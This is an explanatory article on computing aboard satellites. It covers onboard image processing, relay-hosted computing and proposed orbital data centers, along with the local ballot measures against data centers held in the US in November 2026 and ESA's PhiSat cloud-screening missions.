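# Satellite companies and computing in orbit after the US votes against data centers in November 2026

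## Computing on satellites and in ground data centers

Orbital computing is the processing of data by computers aboard satellites. It ranges from a chip that sorts a satellite's own photographs before transmitting them to Earth, to planned fleets of satellites that would run artificial intelligence (AI) for people on the ground. Interest in these fleets grew quickly in 2025 and 2026 because companies building AI were struggling to get enough electricity on the ground. It grew further in November 2026, when voters in ten US states backed limits on new data centers. Whether satellites could relieve the pressure on ground data centers depends mostly on whether they process only their own data or also run AI for people on Earth.

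### What a data center does

A data center is a building full of computers that serves users over networks. Web search, photo storage, company databases and AI chatbots all run in such buildings. Servers, the computers that do the processing, use about 60% of the electricity on average, according to *Energy demand from AI* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use. Storage uses about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% in the efficient facilities of the largest cloud companies to over 30% in less efficient ones that ordinary companies run for themselves. Batteries and backup generators supply power during outages.

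On a satellite, solar panels replace the grid connection, and batteries supply power when the satellite is in Earth's shadow. Radiators, panels that shed heat as infrared radiation, replace the cooling plant. A radio or laser link replaces the fiber-optic cable.

AI work consists of training and inference. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output, using a large body of data. Inference runs the finished model on new input. Training a large model can take weeks on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a single inference may run on one small computer.

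*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes inference for a model that reads images and writes text. The software cuts a picture into patches and encodes them as tokens, the units the model works on. The model processes these together with the words of an instruction, then writes its answer one token at a time. This kind of inference appeals to satellite operators with limited radio links because an Earth observation image can reach about 45 megapixels, while the answer may be a single sentence.

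### Power as the measure of size

Companies and planners state a data center's size in watts because a utility has to deliver that power and the cooling system has to remove nearly all of it as heat. Floor area is a poor guide because the equipment has become much denser. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and by 2027 one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Chip counts are also a poor guide because each generation of chips differs from the last.

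A comparison in watts shows how much ground infrastructure a satellite could replace, but not how many requests it could answer, because the energy per request varies by task and over time. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

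Computing systems in orbit and on the ground vary widely in how much power they use. OrbitsEdge, a Florida startup, designed its Edge1 computer to take 10 watts from the satellite that carries it, according to *OrbitsEdge’s First Mission to Space is a Shoe In*, published by the space-industry outlet Payload. *What if AI data centres were put in space?* (Vale, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, suggests 28 kilowatts of solar power for a small satellite holding the equivalent of one server rack. The same briefing puts the largest ground sites now under construction at around 1 gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts.

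The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, up 17% from 2024. That is an average draw of about 55 GW over the year's 8,760 hours.

| System | Power | Multiple of Edge1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edge1 onboard computer | 10 W | 1 |
| Small satellite with the equivalent of one server rack | 28 kW | 2,800 |
| Large ground campus | 1 GW | 100 million |
| All data centers, average over 2025 | 55 GW | 5.5 billion |
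| All data centers, average projected for 2030 | 108–114 GW | about 11 billion |

The table usually gives a campus's size as its maximum draw, but its world figures are averages over a year, so the two aren't directly comparable. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, converts average draw to capacity by dividing it by utilization, the fraction of capacity in use. If the world's data centers ran at half their capacity on average, they would have about 110 GW installed.

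The world used about 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centers accounted for roughly 1.7% of it. The IEA projected that data centers would use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total and slightly more than Japan uses today. Its newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the projection to about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Under either projection, data centers' average power demand grows by 10 to 12 GW a year. To put only this growth in orbit, companies would have to launch the equivalent of ten or more of the largest ground campuses each year.

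### How an imaging satellite delivers a picture

Most imaging satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. They cannot hover there. A satellite's orbital period $T$ follows from its distance $r$ from the center of the Earth:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{r^3}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that expresses the strength of Earth's gravity. At an altitude of 500 km this comes to about 95 minutes, or roughly fifteen orbits a day. Earth turns by about 24 degrees during each orbit, so successive tracks cross the equator some 2,600 km apart and the camera passes over a different strip of ground each time.

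The satellite photographs a target as it passes over and stores the images until it comes within view of a ground station, an antenna site that receives its data. From an altitude of 500 km, contact lasts at most eleven or twelve minutes from horizon to horizon. The useful part is shorter because hills and the long path through the air degrade the signal when the satellite is low in the sky. The Earth turns during each orbit, so the satellite usually passes within view of a given station on only some of the day's orbits. Any data the downlink (the radio or laser link to the ground) cannot carry during one pass has to wait for another.

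The images then travel to a ground data center, where software turns them into something a customer can use. *StarMind* (2026), a proposal for sharing computing work among satellites, describes this sequence of storing, sending and processing as conventional. Each step adds latency, the delay between an event and a useful answer. More satellites lengthen the queue to send data down, and *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) points to ground stations' limited capacity, the difficulty of scheduling them and the short periods when they can contact a satellite. However, computers on the ground are powerful and technicians can repair them. *StarMind* proposes moving only selected tasks into orbit, mainly time-critical ones.

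Analyzing the images aboard the satellite shortens the sequence, but the onboard computer has limited power and cooling. The satellite's bus supplies electricity, manages temperature and handles communications. Its payload is the equipment that does the work customers pay for, such as a camera and its computer. At 500 km, a satellite can spend up to about 36 minutes of each orbit in Earth's shadow, running on batteries. If power runs short or the payload gets too hot, the bus switches the payload off.

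Huang and colleagues ran into this limit when they operated vision-language models on two satellites. On one, the computer's enclosure warmed from 45°C to 55°C in 48 seconds and the satellite bus cut the power. In a typical three-minute session, a model of about two billion parameters processed only eight frames. They addressed this with software that saves partly finished work to storage so the model can resume where it stopped. In a 72-hour trial on both satellites, the work survived repeated shutdowns. Inference in orbit is therefore practical today, but at a pace that a single small desktop computer could easily match.

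### The three kinds of orbital computing

Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, divides orbital computing into onboard processing (C1), relay-hosted computing (C2) and orbital data centers (C3). These regimes are easiest to tell apart by where the data originate and who uses the result.

In onboard processing (C1), the data originate in orbit, usually in the satellite's own sensors. The user may be a customer on the ground, such as a farmer who gets a crop warning or a defense agency that gets an alert, or the spacecraft itself, which can use the result to navigate or respond to a fault. Turyshev's examples include screening out cloudy images and cutting out the region of interest, which reduce the data the satellite must send down. He argues that operators should judge such a computer by the value it adds to the mission for each extra kilogram and watt, not by the cost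 of a ground data center. Onboard processing displaces little ground computing, only the machines that would have processed the same images.

Relay-hosted computing (C2) is computing added to satellites whose main job is carrying communications. The data arrive through the network from other spacecraft or people on the ground, and the users are the network's operator and its customers. Typical tasks are planning routes for traffic, keeping copies of often-requested files close to users and scanning for attacks. This approach is attractive because the communications business already pays for the spacecraft, its pointing system and its ground links. According to Turyshev, the advantage disappears if the computing needs so much extra power, antennas or ground contact that it becomes a major burden.

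Some relay satellites already carry computers. In January 2026 Kepler Communications, a satellite relay operator, launched ten satellites with laser links between them and about 40 compact Nvidia Orin processors aboard. The Journal of Space Commerce described this as the largest computing cluster in orbit at the time. Two computing nodes from Axiom Space, which develops space infrastructure, launched with the first group of Kepler's relay satellites. According to Axiom Space's *Orbital Data Centers*, the intended customers are satellites and other spacecraft.

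The users of an orbital data center (C3) and their stored data are mainly on Earth, so the input has to be sent up and the results sent back down. A person who asks a chatbot a question gains nothing from having the computer in orbit. The reasons to build one are therefore the benefits to its owner, chiefly sunlight and not having to wait for a grid connection. Of the three, only this one competes directly with ground data centers, so only it could take over a large share of their work.

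Large orbital data centers for training AI are the least developed kind. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates technology and spending for Congress, judged in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that small centers for processing data generated in space may be closer to maturity. As of April 2026, no one had launched and assembled solar arrays in space as big as the large centers would need.

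Researchers differ on how much of the work now done on the ground would suit such a system. Turyshev expects it to suit a narrow set of long, computation-heavy jobs that can wait and that exchange little data with the ground, such as rendering video offline or running a simulation thousands of times with random variations. He considers interactive services tied to users and storage on Earth poor candidates. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* (2026) proposes wider use, both for training large models and for taking on work when demand peaks or a natural disaster strains facilities on the ground. Turyshev also favors long training runs in orbit if the data are already there. Emergency shifts fit his analysis less well, because the data would have to be sent to orbit at short notice.

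Turyshev says that the labels are his own and that the field has no standard set. Some projects fall between them. *Deep Tech to Space* outlines a constellation that would rent computing to many customers at once, as a cloud company does, but would process data from client satellites. Its hardware resembles an orbital data center, but its use of satellite data makes it closer to onboard processing. The type of chip does not determine the label either. The satellite Starcloud-1 carries Nvidia H100 hardware of the kind used in AI data centers, but a ground campus has vastly more of it.

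News reports often call all three kinds "space data centers" or "orbital data centers". Space Explored's *What are orbital data centers* (2025) applied the term to satellites that screen their own imagery and send down alerts. An older trade report, Data Center Frontier's *Data Centers in Orbit?*, used it for OrbitsEdge's plan to reduce satellite data before transmission. Researchers also use the term broadly. *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers* uses one name for both image analysis and work sent up from Earth. The term is broad partly because people kept using it as the idea changed. Vale notes that the idea began with processing observation data in orbit and then grew into AI data centers for users on the ground.

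New Space Economy's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) makes a harsher claim about small onboard computers and orbital data centers: "the confusion between them is doing much of the selling." Nobody has measured this effect, but a successful 10-watt computer could plausibly lend credibility to a gigawatt plan that shares little with it besides a name. Saxena's news story *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (2026) covers both Edge1 and an application by the rocket company SpaceX to operate up to one million data center satellites. It distinguishes the two, naming cooling, launch costs and transmission delays as the obstacles to moving from small onboard computers to facilities that serve customers on Earth.

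## The votes of November 2026 and the satellite executives' response

On November 3, 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or expressed opposition to data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. Two weeks later, satellite executives at a trade event in New Orleans argued that the result strengthened the case for putting some computing in orbit.

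### What the voters decided

Each vote applies only to the place that held it, and no state held a statewide vote on data centers. Of the 41 contests, Ohio held 21, Illinois seven, Maine four, Kansas three, and six other states one each. Limits won in nine of these ten states. News reports often say that voters in ten states backed restrictions, but North Dakota's only contest was in Harwood, where limits did not win.

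| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Applied zoning rules to unzoned land | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
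| Expressed opposition in a non-binding vote | 2 | Illinois |
| Declined to express support in a non-binding vote | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Refused to rezone residential land | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Refused to add data centers as an approved land use | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Rejected terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

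Nine of these votes are not binding. Of the other 31 that went against data centers, 17 were bans, but 12 of those were partial, as some have narrow exceptions and others cover only large data centers. The Maine moratoriums expire after six months. Grove City and Janesville can still get a large data center if their voters approve it, and Perry's measure affects only developers of very large data centers who want certain tax incentives. Mahoney (2026) overstates the results in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, writing that, outside Harwood, voters either banned construction or halted every planned facility.

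The 41 contests were not a random sample of American towns either. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, reports that Ballotpedia knew of 38 measures for the year in September, and that citizens' petitions had put 31 of them on the ballot. People rarely organize a petition unless a developer has shown interest in their town and enough neighbors object. So the 40 wins mostly show how residents vote when a data center might be built nearby. The margins were still wide, with 77% of voters across the measures rejecting data center development, according to Mahoney.

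Fortune counted 45 measures, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026), while Mahoney writes of nearly 40. The total depends partly on which measures a source includes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a separate tracker, covers questions directly about data centers, as well as voter-approval rules that petitioners wrote to stop a data center.

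Statewide efforts to limit data centers had already failed by then. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a state moratorium, and MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says communities turned to local ballot measures instead. In Ohio, the group Conserve Ohio wanted a constitutional amendment banning all large data centers. It needed 413,000 valid signatures by July 1 and had collected 76,626 in June, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Data center ban fails to make fall ballot* (2026). The group now aims for the fall of 2027. It will need more signatures then, because Ohio sets the requirement as a share of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout in November was a record (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

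Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums on data centers before election day (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The ballot was therefore also not the main source of local limits there.

### Grove City's thresholds

WOSU's *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments* (2026) reports that voters in Grove City, a suburb of Columbus, approved a city charter amendment that restricts large developments without banning them. A development now needs voters' approval if it uses more than 50 acres of land, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The amendment also sets enforceable standards for a project's impact on the community.

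Supporters had a particular project in mind. Headwaters, a Texas developer, wants to build a campus of at least six server warehouses, according to *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent large developments* (Geniusz, 2026). A residents' petition, *Say "NO" to the Rensch Rd Data Center in Grove City, Ohio!*, puts the site at more than 300 acres, six times the new threshold. It asked the city council not to annex the land and to pause all data centers until residents were fully informed.

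The water limit also matches the campaign's estimates. A guest on The Grove Guys, a local podcast, estimated that the town's hospital uses about 40,000 gallons a day and that a data center of the planned size would typically use 500,000 to a million. A developer could probably stay under the limit with a cooling system that recirculates its water. Fitting a large campus on 50 acres would be much harder, as would running one on 20 MW, a fiftieth of what the largest sites under construction will draw.

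Geniusz reports that opponents argued Issue 28 could hurt growth unrelated to data centers, because the thresholds apply to any kind of development. They have a point, since a distribution warehouse or a factory can easily need 50 acres.

In Janesville, any project costing more than $450 million on the site of a former General Motors assembly plant now needs voters' approval. According to Ballotpedia News, the city council was considering a proposal in February for an 800 MW campus of 11 buildings at an estimated $8 billion, nearly 18 times that threshold.

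### Why people wanted limits

Most of the evidence on voters' motives comes from organizers, commentators and residents whom reporters interviewed, so it shows which complaints were common more reliably than which mattered most. Electricity bills come up in nearly every account. Jamil Davis, an organizer with the group Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people raised utility bills and data centers at almost every door. Davis also objected that companies choose to build in marginalized and mostly Black communities, which then live with the pollution. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control as the main concerns across the ten states.

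Residents of Trenton, a city of about 15,000 in southwestern Ohio, made most of these complaints. The developer Prologis is building a 250 MW data center there on 140 acres near homes, soccer fields and farmland. In July the city council agreed to exempt the developer from 75% of the property tax on the buildings' value for 15 years, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). Residents had spent months objecting to the noise, the likely effect on utility bills and the environmental damage. Others worried about secrecy and about losing the town's character, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026).

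That same week, a group of residents petitioned to ban data centers above 25 MW. The council declined to put the ban on the November ballot, so the residents went to the Ohio Supreme Court. Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot* reports that the court ordered the city to hold the vote. The ban won 80% of the vote. By then the site had been under construction for months, and a ban on new data centers doesn't necessarily apply to a project already under way.

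Alex Roark, a former Federal Communications Commission (FCC) official who now runs a policy group, thinks voters were objecting to more than any one nuisance. In Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026), he argues that they were reacting to a few people gaining power over their lives, rather than deciding whether they are for or against AI. He says data centers made this visible and often arrived under non-disclosure agreements, without any local input. Roark cites no survey, but the Trenton dispute fits his account.

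Nationally, the issue mattered to many voters but was rarely the most important. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House of Representatives. It ranked last of five issues, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%.

### Harwood, Clarksville and Mandan

Harwood, a city of about 940 people, rejected the measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required large industrial projects to go through an independent technical review and at least one public hearing, and required the city to support its approval with written findings, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital, a Texas company, is already developing on the edge of town. Headlines called the result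 a vote in favor of data centers. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, rejected the idea that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers. The measure's supporters blame much of the defeat on the campaign against it, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

The industry won a clearer victory on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, upheld two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). One ordinance allows up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other up to $5 billion for land. Both include leases to the project's companies and agreed payments in place of taxes.

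McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the Clarksville vote concerned the project's financing, not whether to build it. Construction had begun early in the year. One resident told Platt for *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) that from her mother's hospital window she had watched crews raze a wooded hillside in January. A no vote would have changed the terms of a project already under construction, so Clarksville is a weak test of whether towns want data centers.

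Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15, so it has no result as of December 5. Its measure would prohibit data centers with a combined demand of 25 MW or more. More than 700 residents signed the petition for it after the company Stark Power proposed a $3.4 billion project, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). Stark Power has not started construction and still needs the city's approval, so the vote could stop the project. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8.

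McCauley counted 47 measures decided in 2026 by mid-November, of which 46 went against data centers. Including Clarksville's two measures, the total is 46 of 49.

### The panel in New Orleans

On November 18 the Broadband Nation Expo, a trade event for broadband and data center companies, held a panel on orbital data centers. Saxena names three speakers, all of whom had something to gain from interest in the subject. Rick Ward is the founder and chief technology officer of OrbitsEdge, the startup behind the Edge1 onboard computer. Tom Stroup is president of the Satellite Industry Association, a trade group. Grant Kirkwood is chief executive of Contrivian, a connectivity company in San Francisco. His interest is less direct, since more computing in orbit would increase demand for links to it.

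The argument that Saxena sets out is Ward's, and it would be wrong to assume that Stroup or Kirkwood shares every step.

Ward says a data center may be worth a great deal to the country but brings only modest value to the place that hosts it. This makes local approval hard to win, which he sees as the case for computing in orbit.

He then says that a company can build a data center in about two years, while two nuclear reactors took close to 20. Until new power plants open, he says, data centers have to rely on gas turbines and large solar arrays, and their demand for electricity keeps growing.

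However, Ward says computing in orbit has to start with small jobs that benefit from processing on board, because builders cannot start with gigawatts. He doesn't propose to launch a replacement for these data centers now. He expects defense agencies to be early customers, and also gives the example of farmers, who he says "need the information, not necessarily the pictures." He concedes that computing costs far more in orbit today than on the ground.

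Before the November votes, ERP Today's *AI’s Data Center Crunch Sends Compute Ambitions into Orbit* had listed community resistance among the pressures pushing the industry to test computing in orbit. The votes added binding limits, and Ward's argument depends on how much those limits constrain the industry.

### Whether local limits reduce computing or move it

Nothing in the measures prevents a developer that loses in one town from trying another, and places like Clarksville remain open. The United States has more than 35,000 municipal and township governments, and the binding votes of November 3 cover about 30 of them at most. It is too early to know how many of the blocked projects will reappear elsewhere.

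A developer that moves a project still loses time and money, and the new site may be farther from a strong grid connection. If enough towns refuse, some projects will never find a site, and total capacity will be somewhat lower than it would have been.

State governments could have a much larger effect than townships, because a developer can avoid a township far more easily than a state like Texas. Rob Gramlich, whose consulting firm Grid Strategies studies power markets, told Broadband Breakfast that Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Arizona elected candidates who had promised to pause, limit or put conditions on data centers. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa pledged to halt approvals until the legislature passes protections. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, backed a statewide moratorium.

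States can also overrule local objections to data centers, though politicians who do so may lose votes. In Utah, a state body with the power to override county zoning approved early plans for Stratos, an AI campus of up to 9 GW. The body's chair, state senate president Stuart Adams, lost his Republican primary in June by 43% to 34%, in a race where the project was a central issue.

Even if several large states banned data centers, companies could still build in other states and countries. A company would choose orbit only if it were cheaper or faster than the best site still available on the ground. The votes make ground sites somewhat more expensive and slower to develop, but orbital data centers would gain business only if that closed a cost gap that Ward himself describes as large. Timing is also a problem. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* is fairly optimistic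 about the long-run economics but considers orbital data centers unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030. Maine's new moratoriums will expire years before then.

Replacing just one data center campus would also take many satellites. The campus proposed in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require about 29,000 at 28 kW each, the power of the small satellite in Vale's briefing for the European Parliament. The European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites of all kinds in orbit in January. Larger satellites would reduce the number needed.

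### Which grievances orbit would remove

Suppose orbital data centers did become affordable. They would answer some of the voters' complaints much better than others.

| Complaint | If the computers were in orbit |
|---|---|
| Higher electricity bills | They would run on their own solar power. Bills could still rise where a utility had already built for a data center that left. |
| Water use | They would use no local water for cooling. |
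| Noise, traffic and loss of farmland | The host town would be spared. Launch sites would get more of the noise and traffic. |
| Air pollution | The computers would need no gas turbines, but rockets emit soot and greenhouse gases. |
| Little benefit to the town | The town would have no burden, and no tax revenue or jobs either. |
| Secrecy and no local say | Residents would have no vote at all. |
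| Power in the hands of a few companies | This would probably get worse. |

Moving data centers to orbit would address the physical complaints best. Brookings' *Orbital data centers feasibility gap is a governance risk* says the move could ease the heavy demands for electricity and water that lead communities to push back, but that researchers question whether large facilities could be cooled in space.

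The effect on electricity bills is not certain. Georgetown Law's *Data Centers May Be Skyrocketing… Literally* explains that when a utility builds lines and plants for data centers that then leave, the remaining customers have to cover the cost. Utilities try to prevent this with longer contracts, but those only partly protect customers. The problem is the same whether the computers go to orbit or to Arkansas. Georgetown Law also points to the soot and greenhouse gases from launches, which vary widely with the type of rocket and the orbit.

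Moving data centers into orbit would give residents less control over them than they have now. In Trenton, a petition with 336 valid signatures started the process that led to a ban. Residents could not use a city petition to ban a satellite, because the federal government licenses satellites. If Roark is right that voters object to a few people holding so much power, moving the computers into orbit is unlikely to satisfy them. Very few companies can launch on this scale, and the largest, SpaceX, has applied to operate up to a million data center satellites.

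There are also cheaper ways to deal with the mismatch that Ward describes than launching data centers into orbit. If a host town gains too little, the developer can pay it more, or the council can offer smaller tax breaks. Trenton's council agreed to forgo three quarters of the tax on the buildings before they existed. Perry's new rule moves partway in the other direction by requiring guarantees in return for tax incentives. In Congress, a Senate permitting bill would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require. Such measures wouldn't satisfy people who don't want a data center nearby, but they address the financial mismatch directly.

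### Plant Vogtle and the wait for power

Ward's argument about electricity is stronger than his political one. Saxena illustrates it with the two newest reactors at Georgia Power's Plant Vogtle, which took 15 years and $36.8 billion to complete. The second entered service in 2024. Together they supply about 2.2 GW, enough for two of the largest data center campuses. Data centers' demand is projected to grow by 10 to 12 GW a year, and utilities would have to complete about five such pairs every year to meet that growth with reactors alone.

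But reactors are the slowest way to add power, and Vogtle was slow and expensive even for a nuclear project. Developers can build a solar farm in a year or two once they have the land and a grid connection, and Ward himself mentions that data centers use solar arrays and gas turbines in the meantime. It would be fairer to compare the wait for solar or gas power, including any wait for a grid connection, with the time it takes to build and launch satellites with the same power.

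Orbital projects also face delays. A Vulcan rocket failed on November 15, three days before the panel, destroying 40 Amazon satellites. Saxena reports that Vulcan rockets could stay grounded for months.

Still, the shortage of power is real, and it is worst where the plans are biggest. Gramlich says companies in Texas have asked to connect roughly 200 GW of large new loads, and he considers it impossible to supply them all. The Texas grid's record peak demand is about 85.5 GW. Developers often file more requests than they mean to build, so the true demand is probably well below 200 GW, but even 100 GW would more than double the peak. Texas would still be short of power if all 41 contests had gone the industry's way.

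### Why the small tasks have little to do with the votes

The last step in Ward's argument, that the first tasks must be small, is sensible engineering, and it also describes what his company sells. A data center just large enough to need a public vote in Grove City would use as much power as two million of OrbitsEdge's 10-watt Edge1 computers.

The small computers also wouldn't do a data center's work. They would process satellite images rather than chatbot requests, so OrbitsEdge gains no customers when a town blocks a campus. The votes may help it indirectly by making investors more interested in any company associated with orbital computing. Satellites collect more imagery than their radio links can send to Earth, which gives farmers and defense agencies a reason to buy the service regardless of how the 41 contests turned out.

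## PhiSat-1 and the limit on sending images to Earth

Engineers were moving image analysis into orbit years before the votes. In September 2020 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched PhiSat-1, an AI experiment on a satellite about the size of a cereal box. The experiment's computer picked out cloudy images so that the satellite would not use scarce radio time sending them. *The Φ-Sat-1 mission* (Giuffrida, Fanucci and Meoni, 2021) describes it as the first mission to run a deep neural network on a dedicated AI chip aboard a satellite.

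### Why the downlink falls behind

Gianluca Furano, ESA's lead for onboard computing, told Intel, which made the chip, that sensors produce 100 times more data with each generation, while the capacity to download it grows only three- to fivefold. These are round numbers, but if they held, the ratio of data produced to download capacity would grow at least 20-fold with each generation.

*Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the commercial imaging satellite WorldView-3 can photograph 680,000 km² a day, and that a scene of 13 by 112 km takes up about 40 gigabits after compression. A full day's imaging is therefore about 2.3 terabytes. The satellite's radio sends at most 1.2 gigabits a second, so it would have to transmit for more than four hours. Li and colleagues put usable contact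 at about five minutes a pass, so sending one day's images would take some 50 passes. The operator has to either take fewer pictures or pay for a lot of antenna time.

*OrbitChain* (2025) gives similar figures for Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites: each generates about 2.7 TB a day, its ground stations can receive 1 TB, and some data wait up to 30 days. That deficit would soon fill a satellite's storage, so the 2.7 TB probably describes the data before compression. Still, when Li and colleagues simulated a satellite that took pictures faster than it could send them, the wait for new images kept growing.

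Many of the images in such a queue are useless, because clouds cover about two thirds of the planet at any time.

### How PhiSat-1 screened its images

The camera photographed a strip 310 km wide, with each pixel covering 75 m of ground, according to eoPortal's *PhiSat-1 & -2 Nanosatellite Mission*. The camera was hyperspectral, meaning it recorded many narrow bands of color, which makes the files large.

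The chip was Intel's Myriad 2, which also runs smart cameras and a $99 selfie drone. Spacecraft normally carry radiation-hardened chips, which can be two decades behind commercial ones. ESA had never tested such a complex chip for radiation resistance. Testing began with 36 hours in a beam at the CERN laboratory, and the Myriad 2 passed without modification.

*CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes the neural network that ran on PhiSat-1. The software reduced each image to three color bands, and the network calculated the probability that clouds covered at least 70% of the image. The satellite was meant to delete images classified as cloudy and send the rest to Earth.

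Nobody had any pictures from the new camera to train the network on, so the team altered 21,546 Sentinel-2 images to resemble its output. They first trained the network with a 30% threshold, to teach it the shapes of clouds, and then adjusted its final layers for 70%. They also made it reluctant to delete, by doubling the penalty for calling a clear image cloudy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[\,y_i \log \hat{y}_i + 2(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\,\right]$$

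Here $y_i$ is 1 for an image labeled cloudy and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's predicted probability that the image is cloudy. Training minimizes $L$.

The finished network took up 2.1 megabytes, small enough to replace by radio. It needed 325 milliseconds and 1.8 watts per image, and it was right 92% of the time:

| | Classified as cloudy (delete) | Classified as not cloudy (send) |
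|---|---|---|
| At least 70% cloud | 32.5% of images | 6.8% |
| Less than 70% cloud | 1.0% | 59.7% |

The network therefore flagged 33.5% of the images, which fits the aim Intel reported of saving about 30% of bandwidth. That share of flagged images is only half of what the planet's cloud cover might suggest, partly because the rule keeps any image that is less than 70% cloud. False alarms made up 1% of all images, or 1.7% of the images worth keeping.

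These results come from tests on the ground, and the 43,092 test images included the ones used for training, so the results probably overstate the network's accuracy. On 24 deliberately difficult scenes, the network got only 16 right. It misclassified ice as cloud in an image of the Aral Sea that was 35% cloud and gave the image a 99% probability of cloud, so under the rule the satellite would have deleted it.

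In orbit, the team was more careful than the rule required and at first had the satellite save every image along with the network's classification, so that people could check the classification against the image. ESA's *Cloud mask from ɸ-sat-1* (2020) reports that the filtering worked, and includes a mask that gives the probability of cloud for each part of an image.

### What PhiSat-2 added

ESA launched PhiSat-2 in August 2024 with another Myriad 2 and a much sharper camera, whose pixels cover about 5 m. The satellite weighs 9 kg and cost about €3 million, including launch and a year of operations (Albani, Melega and Longepe, 2026, *The ESA Φsat-2 mission*). It takes about 12 images a day and carries six applications that detect clouds, ships, wildfires and marine anomalies such as algal blooms, draw street maps, and compress images. Engineers can update the applications from the ground.

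The new cloud detector can rank images for transmission as well as discard them. Users can ask for a different threshold, according to ESA's *AI for cloud detection*, and the other applications can use its output to skip cloudy scenes.

The marine application, described by Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, ran correctly in orbit but marked large areas of ordinary sea as anomalous in real images. In a trial on a replica of the satellite's systems, its results had closely matched those from ground servers. The team had trained it before launch on simulated images, which used a different brightness scale from the real ones and came from a satellite with a coarser camera.

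The team then retrained it on 16 real images. On eight others, each stage scored above 94% on F1, a measure that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. The test was small, and the team had made it easier by dropping oil spills and accepting more than one answer in ambiguous areas. As of October 2026, they had not yet uploaded the new version.

An Australian satellite, SpIRIT, had the same trouble with clouds. In *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026) retrained the last layer of its cloud detector in orbit, using ten images, and the detector's F1 score rose by 0.871 on a test of only 20 images, 17 of them cloudy. F1 cannot exceed 1, so the detector had scored at most 0.13 before, even though it had been trained on 76,800 Sentinel-2 samples. CloudScout's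 92% on altered Sentinel-2 images is therefore weak evidence of how well it did in orbit.

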